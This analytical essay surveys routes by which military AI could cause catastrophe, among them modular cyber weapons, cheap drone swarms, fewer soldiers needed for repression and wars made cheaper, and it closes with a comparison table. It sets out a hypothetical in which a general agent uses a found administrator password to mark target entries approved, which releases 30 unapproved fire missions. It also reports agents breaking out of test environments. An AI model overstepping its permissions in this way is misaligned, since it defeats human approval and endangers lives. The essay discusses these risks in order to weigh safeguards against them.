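Dubber and Lazar describe how a state might build an autonomous cyber weapon from modules. Separate modules gather information about the target, handle network traffic, write deceptive emails, look for software flaws and write malicious code. An "operations module" takes an instruction, such as to disrupt another country's elections, works out the steps and directs the other modules. The others are specialised tools, but the operations module has to interpret stolen documents, choose among very different actions and time the attack, so it is general in the relevant sense. Adding one general planner to a set of narrow tools can therefore give an army a general agent.

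In 2025 they conceded that a reliable operations module was still only a technical possibility. The Hugging Face intrusion makes their forecast more credible, since agents got from an isolated test environment into another company's systems without a person directing the attack. They also explain why a state might want such a weapon despite the danger. A small country without nuclear weapons could threaten automatic retaliation against an enemy's power and water supply, even if the enemy had killed its leaders or cut it off from the internet.

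### Mass killing with cheap drones

The computer scientist Stuart Russell warns of a danger that does not require AI to have goals. An army that kills with rifles or hand-flown drones needs roughly one person per weapon. If weapons find and attack people by themselves, a few people can use as many as they can buy. Russell therefore calls such weapons potential weapons of mass destruction, and he points out that they could select victims by age, sex or ethnic appearance.

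Russell and the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that Aguirre co-founded, dramatised the idea in a 2017 short film, *Slaughterbots*. In the film, palm-sized drones with face recognition and a few grams of explosive kill politicians and students. Such a weapon combines ordinary narrow AI programs for recognising people, navigating and steering.

Paul Scharre criticised the film in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum* that December. He argued that its plot depended on several doubtful assumptions: that governments would mass-produce tiny drones for killing on this scale, that there would be no effective defence, and that terrorists could obtain the drones in bulk and coordinate a very large attack. He accepted that terrorists might attack with home-made drones, but on a much smaller scale.

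Estimates of how many people a drone attack would kill depend heavily on the assumptions. Suppose a group launches 10,000 drones at a city. If 90 per cent fly properly, half of those get past the defences, half of those find a person and half of those kill, about 1,100 people die. If only one drone in 20 gets past the nets, guns and jammers, about 110 die, and the attackers would need 100,000 drones to kill as many people as before. Those drones would cost $57.5 million at the $575 assumed earlier for a guided drone. A state could easily afford that, but a terrorist group would struggle to pay for so many drones, let alone arm and launch them unnoticed.

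AI lets drones attack on their own, so they can all arrive at once. A hundred pilots could fly 10,000 drones by hand, each flying one at a time, but at 20 minutes a flight they would need more than 33 hours, and people would take shelter after the first explosions.

The war in Ukraine has since weakened some of Scharre's objections. Governments now buy cheap attack drones by the million, though for use against soldiers and equipment. Defences exist, but Russia's nets and shotgun posts cover only critical stretches of road, and no country could protect all its cities so densely. His doubts about terrorists have held up better. At the first set of success rates in the example, killing as many people as the 2004 tsunami would take about two million drones, roughly the number Ukraine bought in 2024. For the foreseeable future, only a government could mount an attack that large.

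Limiting the spread of these weapons will be difficult. *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of the V-Bat, a drone that can operate in swarms. Its computer performs 100 trillion operations a second, while American export controls at the time started at 4,800 trillion. A rule meant to keep powerful chips out of a rival's data centres would not stop it from building such a drone. The paper also cites a survey of loitering munitions, which are drones that circle until they find a target and then crash into it. The survey found at least 14 models whose specifications suggest they can pursue individual people. Makers and governments are often vague about whether anyone has used those functions without supervision. Grey and Segerie mention a report to the UN Security Council that autonomous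 drones tracked and attacked retreating forces in Libya.

Keeping AI narrow would do nothing to prevent such an attack. It might help the attacker a little, because small specialised programs run on cheap chips and large general models do not.

### Rulers who need fewer people to obey

Governments have killed on this scale without AI. The organisers of the 1994 genocide in Rwanda had at least half a million people killed in about 100 days, many of them with machetes. But they needed a very large number of participants, and a government with autonomous weapons might be able to kill as many people without them.

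The same applies to less extreme forms of repression. Grey and Segerie point out that soldiers can refuse an order, feel sympathy for civilians or get tired. In Moscow in August 1991, members of an elite unit refused to storm the parliament building, and the coup collapsed. Soldiers don't always refuse, and Chinese troops fired on demonstrators in Beijing in 1989, but a ruler still has to take the possibility into account. Simmons-Edler and colleagues warn that machines that replace soldiers on the ground threaten representative government unless there are careful safeguards against their use by a tyrant.

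Automation changes this calculation mainly because it lets a ruler rely only on soldiers who will obey. Suppose an army has 10,000 soldiers and 5 per cent of them would fire on a peaceful crowd. A crackdown that needs 2,000 soldiers will probably fail, because only 500 are willing. If 40 operators with armed drones can do the same work, those 500 are more than enough, and the refusal of the other 9,500 no longer protects the crowd.

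Kyle Bogosian took this danger seriously in *On AI Weapons*, a 2019 essay on the Effective Altruism Forum. He thought AI weapons were somewhat more likely to be a good development than a bad one, and that campaigning against them was not worth the effort. But he wrote that critics should worry less about accidents and moral dilemmas and more about who would control the weapons in a struggle for power inside a country.

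Replacing 2,000 soldiers with drones run by 40 operators and 200 technicians reduces the number of people who must cooperate by almost nine-tenths. The technicians who repair the drones, load their explosives and update their software could still go on strike, but a mechanic in a hangar may find it easier to obey than a soldier facing a crowd.

Keeping military AI narrow does not prevent the concentration of power and may make the problem slightly worse. A targeting program cannot refuse an order, whereas a general model may, as Claude did with some government requests. Such refusals are not a reliable safeguard, because a ruler could retrain the model or buy a more compliant one. They would also be a strange safeguard for a democracy, since a model able to refuse a tyrant could refuse an elected government too. Aguirre lists the concentration of power as a problem that remains even if the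 world never builds general AI. His remedies, such as public ownership and AI assistants loyal to their users, are designed for the economy, not for an army.

### Wars that cost fewer soldiers

Simmons-Edler and colleagues' main argument is about wars between states. A government that sends machines instead of soldiers loses fewer troops, so starting a war does it less political damage. The researchers assume for the sake of argument that autonomous weapons obey the ordinary rules of war and kill no more civilians than human soldiers would. Even then, better engineering would make the problem worse, because better machines replace more soldiers.

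When an invader fights with machines, a weak country that can't kill the invader's soldiers may turn to terrorism and assassination, because it has no other way to hurt the invader. Equally strong rivals may become more willing to start small clashes, any of which could escalate. Machine warfare also leaves fewer witnesses on the battlefield, so crimes and failures are easier to hide.

Bogosian's favourable overall judgement and the concern about more frequent wars can both be correct. Grey and Segerie set out the usual moral defence of autonomous weapons, which is that machines don't panic or take revenge, that they could apply the law more consistently than frightened soldiers, and that a faster war might end sooner. They answer that current systems behave unpredictably and that the law of war is hard to turn into code. But even if the defenders are right and machines halve the deaths in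 each war, total deaths would rise by half if governments started three times as many wars.

Nobody has measured that increase. Lin-Greenberg's wargames support the idea that governments take more risks with drones, but players also responded more mildly when they lost one. Simmons-Edler and colleagues rely mostly on historical analogy and political reasoning. Founders Pledge, an organisation that advises donors, reached a comparable view in its 2022 report on autonomous weapons and military AI. The organisation sees these technologies as multiplying existing dangers, above all war between great powers, and places more hope in confidence-building measures between rivals than in a formal ban.

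As a remedy, Simmons-Edler and colleagues propose that armies send autonomous weapons into combat only with a meaningful number of soldiers alongside. Aggressors would then still have to risk their own soldiers, but only because the rule exposes soldiers to dangers that a machine could face for them. A government defending its own territory has no reason to accept such a rule, and an aggressor is unlikely to adopt it voluntarily.

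### Whether narrowness lasts

In 2024, Simmons-Edler and colleagues also advised researchers to resist the use of large pretrained models in autonomous weapons. They argued that specialised models are easier to perfect and fit better into existing chains of command, while general models would make it easier to build weapons that fight without people. Palantir had already provided a worrying example in 2023, when it demonstrated a language model that recommended missiles, artillery or aircraft to a commander. The model's performance reportedly deteriorated during use, and someone had to intervene to restore it.

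Three years later, language models were part of Maven during a major war. The weapons themselves have stayed closer to the advice, partly because a drone has little room for batteries and chips, so its computer runs small models. Headquarters do not have this limit, so staff officers will probably use general-purpose models long before munitions carry them.

Rivalry is one reason for this. If general models let one army plan faster, its competitors will feel pressure to adopt them too, as Robert Work feared would happen with delegation to machines. Convenience is another reason, since an officer who can ask one program about fuel, weather and intercepted calls has little wish to learn a separate program for each.

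A third reason is safety, which makes the trend harder to resist. Aguirre observes that a car needs broad knowledge of the world to drive reliably, even though driving looks like a narrow task. The same is true of targeting. A detector can find a building, and another program can estimate how it will collapse. But software would have to connect painted walls with a website and a change in who comes and goes each morning to identify that the building has become a school. A general model is much better suited to that than a set of detectors. After Minab, a commander could reasonably want a general model to check every target on the list to protect civilians, which would make the model part of the army's kill chain.

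Drexler is more hopeful that limits will hold. He argues that a general agent offers little that a set of well-coordinated services can't provide, and that competition gives organisations little incentive to hand strategic decisions to AI. The record so far partly supports him, since language models in Maven suggest and summarise, and officials insist that people decide. But most decisions in a kill chain are tactical rather than strategic, and an army gains a great deal by making them faster. Aguirre also concedes that greatly increasing one of his three properties tends to increase the others, and that an extremely general and capable system may be hard to keep from becoming autonomous.

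### What a general agent would inherit

In 2003, a general agent trying to cause an air strike would have had to deceive many people working on separate systems. Maven now links most of the steps from detection to firing. Engineers built these links for narrow tools and human users, but the links may work equally well for any program with the right permissions. Palantir apparently replaced Claude smoothly, which shows how easily such a platform can take in a new model.

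Suppose an army gives a general agent permission to merge duplicate entries in a target database. Some duplicates have different approval records, which block the merge. The agent finds an administrator's password in an old file, marks all the duplicates as approved and completes the merge. The platform then forwards 30 unapproved fire missions to batteries whose crews have learned to trust it. The agent causes this without aiming to kill anyone, and it behaves much as OpenAI's models did when they broke into shared infrastructure to deal with a test.

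Nothing like this is publicly known to have happened in a military system, and there are several ways to prevent it. A single platform can keep a complete record of who changed what, which paper and separate databases never provided. Dubber and Lazar recommend dividing critical networks into segments and keeping manual overrides. They wrote this advice for power and water systems, but it suits artillery equally well. Aguirre would require a guarantee, meaning a stated probability of failure and a reason to believe it. Engineers can already prove simple properties of short programs, and they might be able to prove, for example, that no fire mission leaves the platform until a person has turned a physical key.

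These measures are easiest to introduce while the tools are still narrow, but that is also when they seem least necessary. An army that believes narrow AI is safe may connect its sensors and weapons without barriers that it will need later. Aguirre considers it crucial that any AI in weapons and command systems be trustworthy and secure, and he doesn't think current AI is either.

### The routes compared

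The table compares an army that uses only narrow AI with one that gives the same work to general agents. The last row instead compares the narrow-AI army with one that never connected its systems.

| Route to catastrophe | Effect of keeping AI narrow | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|
| An AI pursues goals nobody intended | Removes it, unless one of the joined parts is a general planner | Good that general agents can break out of a task, as at Hugging Face; none yet of a catastrophe |
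| A cyber weapon spreads out of control | Lowers it, because simple code can't plan or adapt | Moderate: the worms of 2017 spread widely without any planning |
| Joined parts behave in ways nobody designed | Lowers it, because each part can do less | Weak: reasoning and small examples |
| War by escalation, including a flash war | Leaves it, apart from the share due to language models that advise escalation | Weak: theory and a few wargames |
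| Governments start more wars because fewer soldiers die | Leaves it | Weak: historical analogy, with some support from wargames |
| A state kills civilians en masse with cheap drones | Leaves it, or raises it slightly by keeping the drones cheap | Moderate for the technology, which is largely in use; none for an attack on this scale |
| Rulers need fewer people to obey them | Leaves it, or raises it slightly because narrow tools can't refuse | Weak: a few historical cases of soldiers who refused |
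| A general agent takes over links built for narrow tools | Raises it, if armies later add general agents without new barriers | Weak: language models have joined Maven, but no takeover is known |
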